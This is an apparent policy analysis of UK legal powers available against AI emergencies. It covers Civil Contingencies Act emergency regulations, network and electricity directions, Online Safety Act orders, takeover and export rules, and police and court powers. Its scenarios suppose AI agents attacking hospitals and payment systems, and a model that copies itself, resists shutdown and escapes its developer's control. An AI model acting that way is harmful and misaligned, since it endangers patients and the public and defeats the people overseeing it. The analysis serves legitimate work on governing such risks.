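### Who can make the regulations, and when

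The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal order given on ministers' advice. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make the regulations alone. The Act counts a delay as serious if it might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent or limit such damage. Senior ministers are the Prime Minister, the Secretaries of State and the Commissioners of the Treasury. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet, but he could not make the regulations unless he were also a Secretary of State.

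Section 21 sets three conditions:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. It is necessary to make the regulations in order to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of the emergency.
3. The need for them is urgent.

Ministers can meet the necessity test even if they already have a relevant power. New provision counts as necessary if using the existing law would risk serious delay, if that law might not be effective enough, or if finding out whether it works would risk serious delay.

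That last rule matters for AI because the scope of ministers' other powers is so uncertain. Even with the Cyber Bill in force, lawyers could argue for days about whether a Part 4 direction could apply to a data centre that was working normally while an AI agent inside it attacked someone else. Under the 2004 Act, ministers would not have to wait for the answer, because the doubt itself would make emergency regulations necessary.

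Whoever makes the regulations must begin them with a statement that describes the emergency and declares that the conditions are met, that everything in the regulations is appropriate and proportionate, and that they are compatible with the rights protected by the Human Rights Act 1998. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) calls the main tests the "triple lock": an emergency, measures that are necessary and urgent, and regulations that are appropriate and proportionate. Ministers apply all these tests themselves, and nobody outside government has to agree before the regulations take effect, though a court can review the ministers' judgment afterwards.

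### What the regulations could do

Emergency regulations can do anything that an Act of Parliament could do, provided that the person making them is satisfied that it is appropriate for dealing with the emergency. Section 22 lists examples, several of which would be useful against an AI system. Regulations can:

- give a minister or another named person the power to issue orders, in writing or by word of mouth
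- prohibit specified activities
- require a person or organisation to carry out a function
- requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation
- suspend or change other laws
- let the Defence Council, which runs the armed forces, authorise their deployment

The purposes listed in the same section include protecting health services, communications, the supply of money and the activities of banks. A minister could therefore order a data centre to switch off a machine, forbid an AI company to offer a model in Britain or take possession of a server. The owner need not have broken any law.

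Section 23 limits what the regulations can do. They cannot force anyone into military service, ban strikes, alter criminal procedure, or amend Part 2 or the Human Rights Act. Each measure must be proportionate to the part of the emergency it deals with. The regulations must also name the nations or English regions where they apply.

The Act tightly limits the punishments available under emergency regulations. The regulations can make it an offence only to break them, to disobey an order given under them or to obstruct someone carrying them out. Only a magistrates' court, or a sheriff in Scotland, can try these offences. The maximum sentence is three months in prison and a fine at level 5 on the standard scale, which is £5,000 in Scotland and has had no upper limit in England and Wales since 2015. By contrast, the Cyber Bill would allow fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.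 The Act's penalties would do little to deter an AI company worth hundreds of billions of pounds. But if the company's equipment were in Britain, the government would not have to rely on fines, since the regulations could let officials enter the building and disconnect the machines.

Some of the Act's requirements suit floods better than software emergencies. The regulations must provide for a coordinator for each English region they cover, and for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland if they apply there. Ministers responding to an attack on a national payment network would therefore have to appoint separate coordinators for regions such as the North East and the South West. They must also consult the devolved governments unless the matter is urgent, but a failure to consult does not make the regulations invalid.

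### Parliament and the courts

The government has told a parliamentary committee that emergency regulations are "made affirmative" instruments, which take effect when ministers make them but need Parliament's approval to continue. Ministers must lay them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days after being laid unless both Houses have approved them. If Parliament is in recess for more than five days, both Houses must return within five days of the regulations being made.

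Besides approving or rejecting emergency regulations, Parliament can amend them or end them at any time if both Houses agree. MPs can rarely amend ordinary regulations. Emergency regulations lapse 30 days after ministers make them, even if Parliament has approved them. Ministers can make new ones, but the conditions must be met again and Parliament must vote again.

Courts have more power over emergency regulations than over an Act of Parliament. If an Act breaches human rights, a judge can only declare it incompatible with them and leave Parliament to decide what to do. The 2004 Act treats emergency regulations as subordinate legislation for this purpose, even when they amend an Act, so a judge can strike them down. A data centre operator could argue that an order interfered with its property, and an AI company or its users could argue that blocking a chatbot restricted freedom of expression.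 Judges tend to give ministers a lot of leeway in a real emergency. They would probably scrutinise a measure more closely if it affected far more people than the danger required, or if ministers kept renewing it after the danger had passed.

### A worked example: agents disable hospitals and payments

Suppose that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, break into computer systems across Britain early one Monday. Hospitals lose access to patient records and test results, ambulances have to take patients elsewhere, and card payments and cash machines stop working. Investigators trace some of the agents to rented machines in a data centre near London and the rest to servers in Virginia. Nobody knows whether a person is directing them.

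In the Cato Institute's October 2026 article *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an attendee at a California conference recalled an employee of a leading AI company speculating that swarms of agents could take hospital systems offline. The same month, Narayan said a major cyberattack on Britain like a recent one on Australian healthcare was "likely, if not inevitable", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

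The disruption to hospitals alone would make this an emergency, because it may cause illness, injury and death on a scale that clearly threatens serious damage. The payment failure probably counts as disruption of a supply of money, although the Act does not define the term and a lawyer could argue that the money is still in people's accounts. The payment failure may also disrupt the supply of food if shops cannot sell it. Ministers need only one listed harm, so doubts about money and food would not delay them.

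Ministers could also easily show necessity and urgency on the first day. Other laws might give them some power over the hospitals' own systems, but they would be unsure whether they could order a working data centre to disconnect a paying customer, and with patients at risk they could not take a week to find out. A Secretary of State could make the regulations that morning by declaring that arranging an Order in Council would cause serious delay.

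The regulations could then let the Secretary of State give orders to anyone operating a data centre in the UK. An order to the site near London might require the operator to:

- disconnect the machines rented by a named customer from every network within the hour
- leave the machines' storage untouched so that investigators can examine it
- refuse to restart the customer's software, or move it to another site, without permission
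- tell officials who rented the machines and what other equipment that customer uses
- let named officials into the building to check that it has done all this

The Secretary of State could give the order by telephone. The regulations could also protect the operator from lawsuits by its customer and suspend any law that would stop it sharing the customer's details. An order confined to one customer's machines would be much easier to defend in court than one that closed the whole site, especially if other machines there were serving hospitals. If the operator could not tell the machines apart, or the agents had spread to other machines, ministers would have a stronger case for shutting down more of the building.

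The time limits would run as follows if ministers made the regulations on day 1 and laid them before Parliament on day 2:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The regulations take effect, and the Secretary of State orders the operator to disconnect the machines |
| 2 | Ministers lay the regulations before Parliament |
| 5 | Last day for both Houses to meet, if they were in a longer recess |
| 8 | The regulations lapse at the end of the day unless both Houses have approved them |
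| 30 | The regulations lapse at the end of the day even if both Houses approved them |
| 31 | The operator can reconnect the machines unless ministers have made new regulations |

The Act counts the day ministers make the regulations as the first of the 30 days, and the day they lay them before Parliament as the first of the seven. New regulations made on day 30 would run until the end of day 59, and Parliament would have to vote again within seven days of their being laid. Anything officials had already done, such as entering the building or copying a disk, would remain lawful after the first regulations lapsed. But the order to keep the machines disconnected would probably stop binding the operator, because the power behind it and the offence of disobeying it would both have gone.

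By day 30 ministers might no longer meet the conditions. If hospitals were running normally and engineers had removed the agents, ministers would struggle to claim an urgent need for further powers. If the agents had left hidden copies of themselves and investigators expected them to return, ministers could argue that another emergency was about to occur, but they would need to show Parliament some evidence.

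The servers in Virginia are a much harder problem. The attack counts as an emergency wherever it comes from, but that does not give the government any more practical power over servers abroad. The Act expressly allows regulations to apply in British territorial waters, fishing limits and the continental shelf, and does not mention foreign countries. Parliament can make laws about what people do abroad, so a lawyer could argue that emergency regulations can too. The data centre's operator could still ignore the order, because British officials could not enter the building and an American court would be unlikely to enforce the order quickly.

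Ministers could order British network operators to block traffic from the American servers, or order hospitals and banks to cut their links to the services the agents were using. They could also order the British subsidiary of an American AI company to hand over information or suspend its service to British customers. Each measure has drawbacks. Blocking a large cloud provider could disable other services that hospitals need, and agents able to rent new servers could return from a different address.

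Ministers would have to ask Washington for help with the servers themselves. The US government has shown that it can act quickly. When it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, the company could not separate American users from the rest and had to switch the models off for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. That order worked because the company controlled access to the models. A similar order would be less effective against agents running on a copy that the company did not control, but American officials could ask the servers' owners for help. The British government would have to persuade those officials to do so while British hospitals were still offline.

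### A dangerous model that has harmed no one

The Act is much harder to apply to a company that is training a powerful model in Britain and refuses to stop, despite warnings from several respected researchers that the model could escape the company's control and kill large numbers of people. In this scenario, the model has not attacked anyone and the company disputes the warnings.

Ministers would have two ways to argue that an emergency exists. The first is to say that a catastrophe is "about to occur". The phrase suggests an imminent event, such as a dam that engineers expect to burst tonight. But researchers who think a model might become uncontrollable usually cannot give a date, and may disagree about whether it will happen.

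The other argument is that the emergency has already begun. Under section 19, an emergency can be a "situation which threatens serious damage" to human welfare, including one that may cause loss of life. On that reading, the training itself is the emergency, and ministers need not show that a disaster is imminent. The wording supports this argument, but if ministers relied on it alone, the same reasoning would apply to every chemical plant and every laboratory that stores dangerous viruses. These may also cause loss of life, yet few people would call their ordinary operation an emergency. A court would probably expect some evidence that this particular model posed an unusual and immediate danger.

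Urgency would be the greater obstacle, because emergency regulations are for dangers that cannot wait for Parliament. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, LBC reported. Even a minister who accepted that estimate would struggle to use it to show urgency. It covers the whole industry over ten years, which is enough time for Parliament to pass an ordinary Act.

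More specific facts could change the answer:

- The company is about to publish the model's weights, after which nobody could recall it.
- AISI has tested the model and found that it can copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down.
- The company's own staff report that the model has gained access to systems outside the laboratory.

In the last case ministers could plausibly say that an emergency was occurring, even if nobody had yet suffered. Publication of the weights would give them a deadline, which a general warning lacks. They would still have to show that the model threatened serious damage once it was public.

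The 2004 Act has no rule on expert evidence. The minister must be satisfied that the Act's conditions are met, and a court would consider whether the minister had reasonable grounds. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued that American state governors should need objective, verifiable findings before using emergency powers, and that a laboratory's internal warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. It worried that public fear of AI could make emergency rule routine. The argument applies to Britain too, but the standard would be difficult to apply because AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. A company could prevent independent scrutiny and then cite its absence to challenge the use of emergency powers.

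Ministers could improve their chances by ordering less. An order to stop all training might cost the company a great deal, and would have to be in proportion to a danger that experts disputed. An order to give AISI access for two weeks, and to delay release until AISI had finished, would cost much less and would provide the evidence needed for anything stronger. Even this order would need an emergency to exist first, since ministers cannot use the regulations just to find out whether there is one.

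If ministers did stop the training, the order would lapse on day 30 and the model would be as dangerous as before, so they would have to make the same argument to Parliament every month. Each renewal would make the claim of urgency less convincing, because Parliament would have had another month to pass a specific law. The company could also move its training to another country.

Officials have been considering a similar gap, although not specifically for AI. Roger Hargreaves, the director responsible for delivering the review of the 2004 Act, gave evidence to peers on 16 July 2026 (National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026; witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct the transcript). He described businesses whose decisions make sense for them but have wider effects that lead to emergencies, and compared them to polluters. He said the question was whether government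 needed a power to intervene when a company's conduct "might lead to an emergency". The existing powers were very general, he said, and officials were looking at this question in particular. His question suggests that Part 2 does not clearly allow ministers to step in at that stage.

### Why no government has used Part 2

Hargreaves told the committee that Part 2 of the 2004 Act descends from the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which made some of the government's First World War powers permanent. Parliament passed the 1920 Act after a railway strike in 1919 showed how easily supplies of necessities could be interrupted. The Bennett School counted 12 uses of that Act, the last in 1974. The Cabinet Office confirmed in July 2026 that no government had used Part 2 since it replaced the 1920 Act.

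Ministers did not use the Civil Contingencies Act's emergency powers in the 2020 pandemic, although Covid-19 plainly met the conditions on harm and urgency. It caused illness and death, disrupted health services and spread quickly. On 10 February 2020 ministers instead used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 to let police detain people who might be infectious, and they made nine coronavirus-related instruments under existing powers before the new Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March, according to Sinclair (2020). The 1984 Act then provided the legal basis for most restrictions, including England's lockdowns.

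There were practical reasons for this choice. One witness told a parliamentary committee that it would have been difficult to use the 2004 Act to create the regulation-making powers that Scotland and Northern Ireland needed, and "even more untenable" to renew them every month. The Coronavirus Act also postponed local elections and created the legal basis for the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of millions of people who could not work. Regulations under the 2004 Act lapse after 30 days, so they are poorly suited to measures that last a year or more.

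Lent (2020), in *We have special legislation to cope with crises like Covid*, suggested that ministers may have avoided the 2004 Act because of its emphasis on scrutiny. Under the 1984 Act's urgent procedure, Parliament had 28 days, excluding long recesses, to approve regulations, compared with seven days under the 2004 Act. The Lords Constitution Committee later observed that most of the significant new laws had taken effect as secondary legislation, often without Parliament's prior approval. It warned that in an emergency "powers are lent, not granted" to the government. Mason, in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, wrote that officials still disagree about why ministers did not use the 2004 Act.

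The practical explanation is convincing for furlough and the long months of restrictions, but weaker for the first weeks of the pandemic, when a 30-day limit would have mattered less. The 1984 Act helps to explain those weeks. It gave ministers public health powers to restrict movement and close premises, so they could argue that emergency regulations were unnecessary. An AI emergency would be different because ministers have no equivalent law for AI, only a collection of powers written for other purposes.

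The Cabinet Office defended the preference for specific laws in its call for evidence, which ran from 14 July to 4 October 2026. It said ministers usually rely on emergency powers for particular sectors, such as energy or water, because Parliament has already examined whether those powers are proportionate and the people subject to them know what to expect. It described Part 2 as a last resort and said planners at every level should not assume that emergency powers will be available. A plan for an AI emergency that assumes ministers will use the 2004 Act therefore goes against this advice.

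The official inquiry into the pandemic took a more favourable view of Part 2. Its 2025 report on political decision-making recommended that the government consider using the Act as a temporary framework at the start of a serious emergency, until Parliament had passed a more specific law. This approach would suit an AI emergency at least as well as a pandemic, since a month of temporary powers would give Parliament time to write a better law. Mason, however, reported that people widely regard Part 2 as inadequate for a war with an equally powerful enemy.

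Any change to the 2004 Act would need another Act of Parliament, and the government does not plan to finish its review until 2027. The Cabinet Office asked whether the triple lock was still appropriate and promised to respond to the evidence within 12 weeks of the closing date, by 27 December 2026. The National Resilience Committee was due to report by 30 November, according to the Hazards Forum (2026). Dame Angela Eagle, the security minister, told that committee that nobody had used the powers in their current form and that she hoped this would remain the case.

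### Whether the Act answers the calls for new powers

If an AI system were attacking hospitals from a British data centre, ministers could use Part 2 of the 2004 Act to have it switched off within hours. Campaigners for an AI shutdown power have often spoken as if ministers had no such option. Sobel overstated the problem in June 2026 by telling MPs that Britain was "helpless to act in an AI emergency", in the debate published by Parallel Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones was more careful when he proposed a similar power in the Lords in September, saying that the government lacked a "clear statutory power" to order a shutdown. Part 2 is a statutory power, but whether it applies is clear only once serious harm has begun or is very near.

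The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that studies extreme risks, made the most detailed published case for new emergency powers in September 2025. Its report argued that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. The think tank wanted the promised AI bill to let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during an emergency. The report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, told TIME that relying on "20- or 50 year-old legislation" was not necessarily the best approach. He did not name the 2004 Act, which was then 20 years old.

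Emergency regulations could do all three things the think tank wanted, at least to companies and equipment in Britain, so its complaint about powers is too broad. Shaffer Shane had a better argument about speed. He warned that when ministers needed action within hours, they might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". Until ministers make regulations, the 2004 Act does not require AI companies or data centre operators to do anything, such as install equipment that can isolate one customer's machines, keep a secure line to the government open or practise receiving an order. Sobel's clause covered each of these. A Secretary of State could telephone a data centre with a lawful order under the 2004 Act, and the engineer on duty might have no way to verify the call, or to carry out the order without cutting off every other customer in the building.

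## Other powers ministers and regulators could use against an AI system

Without emergency regulations, ministers who wanted to act against an AI system would have to use a power that Parliament granted over something the system depends on, such as a network, an electricity supply or a company's owners. Some of these powers would work within hours, and one could in principle stop a single training run without shutting down the rest of the building. But only some AI emergencies would meet the legal conditions for using each power.

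### Orders to networks and cloud companies

The fastest of these powers is probably section 132 of the Communications Act 2003. Under it, the Secretary of State can order Ofcom to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide an electronic communications network, a communications service or associated facilities. The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary for national security, or to protect the public from a threat to public safety or health. Ofcom must obey, but it sets the terms of its direction to the company.

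Under the section, ministers do not have to consult anyone first, and neither Parliament nor a judge has to approve a direction. A direction lasts indefinitely unless its terms provide otherwise. As soon as practicable after a direction, Ofcom must give the company a chance to object and propose a remedy. Ofcom can also make the company compensate its customers. A company that carries on in defiance of a direction commits an offence under the part of the Act headed *Powers to deal with emergencies*.

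"Public safety" is a wider test than national security, and it does not depend on who or what caused the threat. If AI agents were attacking hospitals from servers in Virginia, ministers could use this section, instead of emergency regulations, to make British internet providers block the traffic. Under the Act, a direction can restrict a company "in the respects set out in the direction", which seems flexible enough to cover such a block.

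It is unclear whether anyone in the AI industry provides a network or a communications service. The Act defines both mainly by the carrying of signals, and it excludes services that supply content. A chatbot company supplies content over other people's networks, so it would have a good case that it provides neither. A data centre is more likely to count as an associated facility, because that term includes facilities that make other services possible over a network, but its operator would argue that Parliament had masts and cable ducts in mind. Ministers would fairly clearly have power over the networks connected to a data centre. Cutting those connections would stop an attack launched from inside the building, but it would also cut off every other tenant.

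The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, better known as a surveillance law, may reach the AI industry more directly. Section 252 lets the Secretary of State give a national security notice to "any telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom". The notice must be necessary in the interests of national security, the conduct it requires must be proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge who oversees the use of these powers, must approve it. Notices exist mainly to make companies help the intelligence services, but the section also mentions dealing with an emergency. Ministers set the deadline for complying. Part 9 of the Act treats whatever the notice requires as lawful, so a customer could not successfully sue a cloud company for obeying.

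A cloud company almost certainly counts as a telecommunications operator, since the Act's definition covers services that help people create, manage or store communications. An AI company probably counts too. The Act defines a communication to include signals between a person and a thing, or between two things, which covers both a message to a chatbot and an agent's instructions to another computer. The definition of an operator also includes anyone who controls a telecommunication system in the UK. Read literally, that includes a laboratory's internal network, so a notice might even apply to a company that was training a model and had released nothing.

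A notice also cannot take the place of a warrant, so ministers could not use one mainly to intercept messages or hack into equipment. Ministers can give one only to an operator "in the United Kingdom", and an American developer could argue that its London office does not control the model. The Home Office's *National security notices code of practice* describes the company's right of review, which could matter a great deal in an emergency. Under the Act's original text, a company could refer a notice back to the Secretary of State and ignore the disputed part until the review was over.

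Companies must keep these notices secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether ministers have ever sent one to an AI developer. In February 2025, the press reported that the Home Office had used a related kind of notice to demand access to Apple customers' encrypted data. Apple then withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. An AI company could likewise withdraw a product from Britain instead of altering it.

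### Cutting the electricity

Two electricity laws would let ministers "pull the plug" on an AI system, as Alex Sobel wanted, by cutting off its electricity, but only if the emergency affected the power supply.

Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 allows the Secretary of State to direct a licensed electricity company to do or not do a particular thing. The direction must be intended to protect the buildings and equipment of the electricity system, or to mitigate an emergency that is disrupting supplies or may do so. The Secretary of State must consult the company first, but does not need anyone's approval. A direction overrides the company's other duties under the Act, and ministers must lay a copy before Parliament unless publication would harm national security or someone's commercial interests.

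A minister could therefore direct the local network company to disconnect a data centre if AI agents running there were attacking power stations. The section would not apply if they were attacking only hospitals, however many patients were at risk.

The Energy Act 1976 goes further, because it applies to businesses that use electricity as well as those that supply it. Under section 2 the Secretary of State can forbid a business to use electricity "for specified purposes or during specified periods". A minister could order a data centre to stop using electricity to train a named model without stopping its other work. On paper, this power is more precise than anything in Sobel's clause. It would also cover electricity from the site's own generators.

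Ministers can use section 2 only while an Order in Council is in force. They can obtain an Order on their own initiative only if an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies makes exceptional powers necessary. The Order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. With their approval it can last 12 months, and they can renew it, so it would suit a long crisis better than emergency regulations.

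Without an Order, the Secretary of State can still restrict the use of electricity to conserve energy, after consulting representatives of consumers and suppliers. A minister who cited conservation to stop a worrying training run would probably lose in court, even though data centres use a great deal of electricity. Since the *Padfield* case of 1968, judges have insisted that ministers use a power for the purpose for which Parliament granted it, and an order aimed at one developer would be hard to defend as energy policy.

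The practical arrangements are also a poor fit for an AI emergency. The UK government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) is a plan for sharing out a shortage. Each local network divides its customers into 18 blocks, which lose power in turns of about three hours. Network companies must be ready to start as soon as possible, and no later than 24 hours after the minister's decision. The plan treats customers as equally as possible, whereas an AI emergency would call for cutting off one site and sparing its neighbours. Engineers could do that most easily if the site had its own circuit.

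The code also protects some data centres from the cuts. A data centre that is "vital to the operation of Essential Services" can apply to stay connected if it cannot install standby generation or cannot run its services on that alone. Sites without this protection normally have diesel generators, so a data centre that lost its mains supply could keep running for a day or more. To shut it down, someone would have to switch off the generators or stop the fuel deliveries. A direction under the 1976 Act could require either, but one under the 1989 Act applies only to electricity companies.

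Ministers would meet resistance if they stretched these laws to control software. When the government proposed a new national security power over the body that runs the grid, the trade association Energy UK (2024) objected that the power looked broader than existing ones and asked ministers to use it only in emergencies.

### Blocking a chatbot

Ofcom can go to court to isolate an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act 2023, the law on illegal and harmful content. One of the two kinds of order available, a service restriction order under section 144, makes other businesses stop supporting the service. The section's examples are payment companies, search engines and advertising networks. *Access denied*, an analysis of the bill by the campaign group Open Rights Group, suggested that such an order could reach hosting companies such as Amazon Web Services. The wording supports that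 reading because it covers any business that helps to provide the service "directly or indirectly". For an AI company, losing its hosting would be far more serious than losing its advertisers.

If that would not be enough to prevent significant harm to people in the UK, section 146 allows an access restriction order, which requires internet providers or app stores to impede British users' access to the service.

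In both cases the court must find that the order is proportionate and weigh the rights of the provider, the businesses receiving the order and the service's users. Ofcom normally finds a breach first and gives the provider a chance to fix it. If the risk is serious enough, Ofcom can skip these stages and apply to the court without telling the provider. The Act also allows interim orders. An urgent case might therefore take days, while an ordinary one would take months.

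The Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that lets users talk only to the chatbot, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers and does not generate pornography, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). Many leading chatbots search the web, so the Act probably covers them at least in part. But Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that Ofcom admitted it lacked the power to deal with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok when people used it to make sexualised images of women and children.

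Parliament responded in April 2026 with the Crime and Policing Act, which lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulations. Osborne Clarke says the power covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the crimes that online services must work hardest to prevent. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expected ministers to use the power. They had evidently not finished doing so by 24 November, when Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described stronger regulation of chatbots as a government plan.

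Even then the Act would deal mainly with what a chatbot tells or shows people. Its priority offences include terrorism, child abuse and fraud, but not the hacking offences in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Ministers could partly close that gap by using regulations to add offences to the list. Loss of control is not an offence, so no addition to the list would cover it.

### Takeovers and exports

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers make some of the strongest orders in British law, but only over changes in ownership. Its long title refers to risks "arising from the acquisition of control" over businesses and assets. The responsible minister can call in a deal for review if they reasonably suspect it may endanger national security, according to HFW's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 two and a half years on*. Since 2024 that minister has been the Chancellor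 of the Duchy of Lancaster, in the Cabinet Office. AI is one of 17 sensitive sectors in which buyers must notify the government of certain deals before completing them.

An interim order can stop the parties from doing anything that would undermine the review, such as handing over source code. The full assessment can take 30 working days, and the minister can extend it by 45 more. By then the minister must clear the deal or make a final order. Section 26 requires proof on the balance of probabilities for a final order, which can impose conditions, prohibit the deal or unwind it, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*. Ministers had made 25 final orders by the time HFW wrote. They must publish notice of each one, and the parties can challenge it in court.

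For a company, control changes when a buyer's share passes 25, 50 or 75 per cent, or when the buyer gains material influence over policy. For an asset, acquiring the right to use it is enough, and assets include ideas and information. Ministers could therefore block a British laboratory from licensing its model weights to a hostile buyer. In 2022 they similarly blocked the licensing of know-how for SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, vision sensors from the University of Manchester. HFW's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 One Year On* includes the case in its notes.

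When an AI company is taken over, ministers could also use a final order to impose conditions, such as giving AISI access to new models or keeping a working shutdown procedure. These conditions can last for years. But building a dangerous model does not trigger the Act if the company's owners stay the same. Ministers also could not reopen Google's purchase of DeepMind, the one that matters most in Britain, because it took place in 2014 and the Act covers only changes of control since November 2020.

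Export controls apply even when an AI system doesn't change owner. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers can require a licence to send listed technology abroad, including by email or file transfer. They used this power in April 2024 to restrict some quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology, and could add an AI model to the list in the same way, without a new Act. They can also tell an exporter that it needs a licence for an unlisted item because a customer might use it for weapons of mass destruction. Sending controlled model weights from Google DeepMind's London staff to colleagues in California would be an export.

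Britain could use export controls to cut foreigners off from a model developed here, as the US government did with Anthropic's models, but they would not stop a model already attacking British computers from inside the country. They are also a weak way to stop a developer publishing its model's weights, because section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 protects the freedom to make information generally available to the public. Ministers can interfere with that freedom no more than is necessary, so they would have to show that no milder measure than a ban would be enough.

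### Police, inspectors and judges

Of these powers, only criminal law already applies to almost everyone in Britain. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids unauthorised access to a computer, and hacking that threatens life or national security can carry a life sentence. The police can get a warrant to enter a data centre and seize machines as evidence, often on the same day, though they may need a circuit judge's approval if the machines hold confidential business records. If a criminal gang had rented the machines, seizing them might end that part of the attack as effectively as any ministerial order.

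The offences depend on what a person knew and intended. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, and its developer commits no hacking offence without knowing or intending that the agent would break into something. If agents behaved outside a test as they did in AISI's July 2026 evaluation, police might still seize the machines while looking for a culprit, but might never find one. Courts could punish a company for corporate manslaughter only after its gross failings had caused a death.

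Parliament has made one kind of AI tool illegal in itself. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes an offence covering AI models optimised to create images of child sexual abuse. The offence applies to companies as well as individuals, and Osborne Clarke lists making, possessing and supplying such a tool among the forbidden acts. The offence depends on what the maker designed the model for, so a general-purpose model would not qualify merely because someone could misuse it. Some provisions of the Act were still not in force in August 2026.

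It is less clear whether the Act also makes it an offence to develop or supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks* describes such an offence, but *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that MPs had rejected proposals to criminalise the developers of harmful chatbots. Clyde & Co may have meant the image-generator offences.

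Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect the public, as far as is reasonably practicable, from risks their work creates. An inspector who believes an activity risks serious personal injury can issue a prohibition notice, which can stop it at once. An appeal does not suspend the notice unless a tribunal agrees, and anyone who ignores the notice can go to prison for up to two years.

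That power is not expressly limited to physical machinery, so it could in theory apply to training a model in London, even before release. It is one of the few powers that could apply to a dangerous model that has not harmed anyone. In practice, an inspector would need evidence that the model could injure people, which the Health and Safety Executive would have to get from AISI or the developer. The developer would argue that Parliament intended the power for physical hazards such as scaffolding and chemical tanks.

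Courts can also act without any AI law. The High Court can grant an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, whenever it considers this "just and convenient". A duty judge can do so at night, without the other side present. The Attorney General could apply to stop a public nuisance, and a hospital trust could apply to protect its own systems. The trust would usually have to promise to compensate the data centre if the order turned out to be wrong. Judges do not normally require this promise from the government when it is enforcing the law.

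An injunction can bind a company that has done nothing wrong. In the *Cartier* case, judges ordered internet providers to block websites selling counterfeit goods, and in 2018 the Supreme Court held that the trade mark owners must pay the cost of complying. A judge could probably make a similar order against a data centre whose customer was attacking a hospital. If the harm has not happened yet, judges want strong evidence that it is imminent, so researchers' general warnings about a model would probably fail for the same reason they would fail under the Civil Contingencies Act.

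### Product safety law as a route to AI rules

None of these powers would create lasting rules for frontier developers. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 is the most likely basis for such rules, because it lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from products sold or used in the UK. Parliament passed it to replace product rules Britain had taken from EU law. In its notes on the 2024 King's Speech, the government said the law would help the country keep up with technological advances "such as AI".

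The main obstacle is the Act's definition of a product, which covers only a "tangible item". Regulations could set safety standards for an AI toy, a domestic robot or a phone with a built-in assistant, but not for a model that people reach through a website. Ministers could require a toy maker to test the chatbot inside its toy, and the toy maker might then demand information from the chatbot's developer, but the regulations would place no duty on the developer itself. The Act also excludes medical devices, aircraft and military equipment, where an AI failure might do serious harm.

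A lawyer might argue that the Act lets ministers regulate the hardware, since the servers that run AI models and the chips inside them are tangible. Ministers might then require manufacturers to build in a secure way to isolate or switch off machines above a certain power, which would meet one of the aims of Sobel's clause. But the regulations must reduce risks that the product itself presents. Opponents would say that the danger comes from the software, and that a minister who regulated chips to control models was using the Act for something Parliament had not approved.

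Regulations would also take months, because ministers would have to consult on them and draft technical standards. The Act's section on emergencies is meant to relax product rules, for instance to get protective equipment to hospitals quickly. The Act is a reasonable basis for rules on AI in consumer goods, but it would not support the short bill's central duty, to test a frontier model before release, because a company could release the model without putting it into any product.

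### What Britain can reach

Most frontier developers are headquartered in the United States or China, so the reach of all these powers depends on what the companies have in Britain. Google DeepMind is the most important case, because its head office and many of its researchers are in London. British courts can order those people to stop work, inspectors can enter their offices, and police can seize their computers. But DeepMind's American parent could continue the same work abroad with other staff. OpenAI and Anthropic also have London offices, but closing those offices would not turn off any model.

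Data centres in Britain are easier to deal with because officials can physically enter them. Their location matters more than the owner's nationality, so an American company's servers near London are as exposed as a British company's. Almost any of the fast powers would apply to them if the conditions for using it were met.

A company that wants to keep its British users and their payments has a reason to obey British law, even if nobody can enforce that law at the company's headquarters. Ofcom found that 64 per cent of adults in Great Britain had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months, as had 81 per cent of children aged 8 to 17 across the UK. The UK government's *Online Safety Act* explainer says that the Act covers a foreign service if it has a significant number of UK users or targets the UK market. The Act can also apply to any service accessible in the UK that poses a material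 risk of significant harm to people there.

Such legal reach is less effective against a company that does not care about its British business. Ofcom fined the American forum 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyer said it would not pay. American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines and regulatory orders. Britain can still order its own internet providers to block such a company, though users can get round a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

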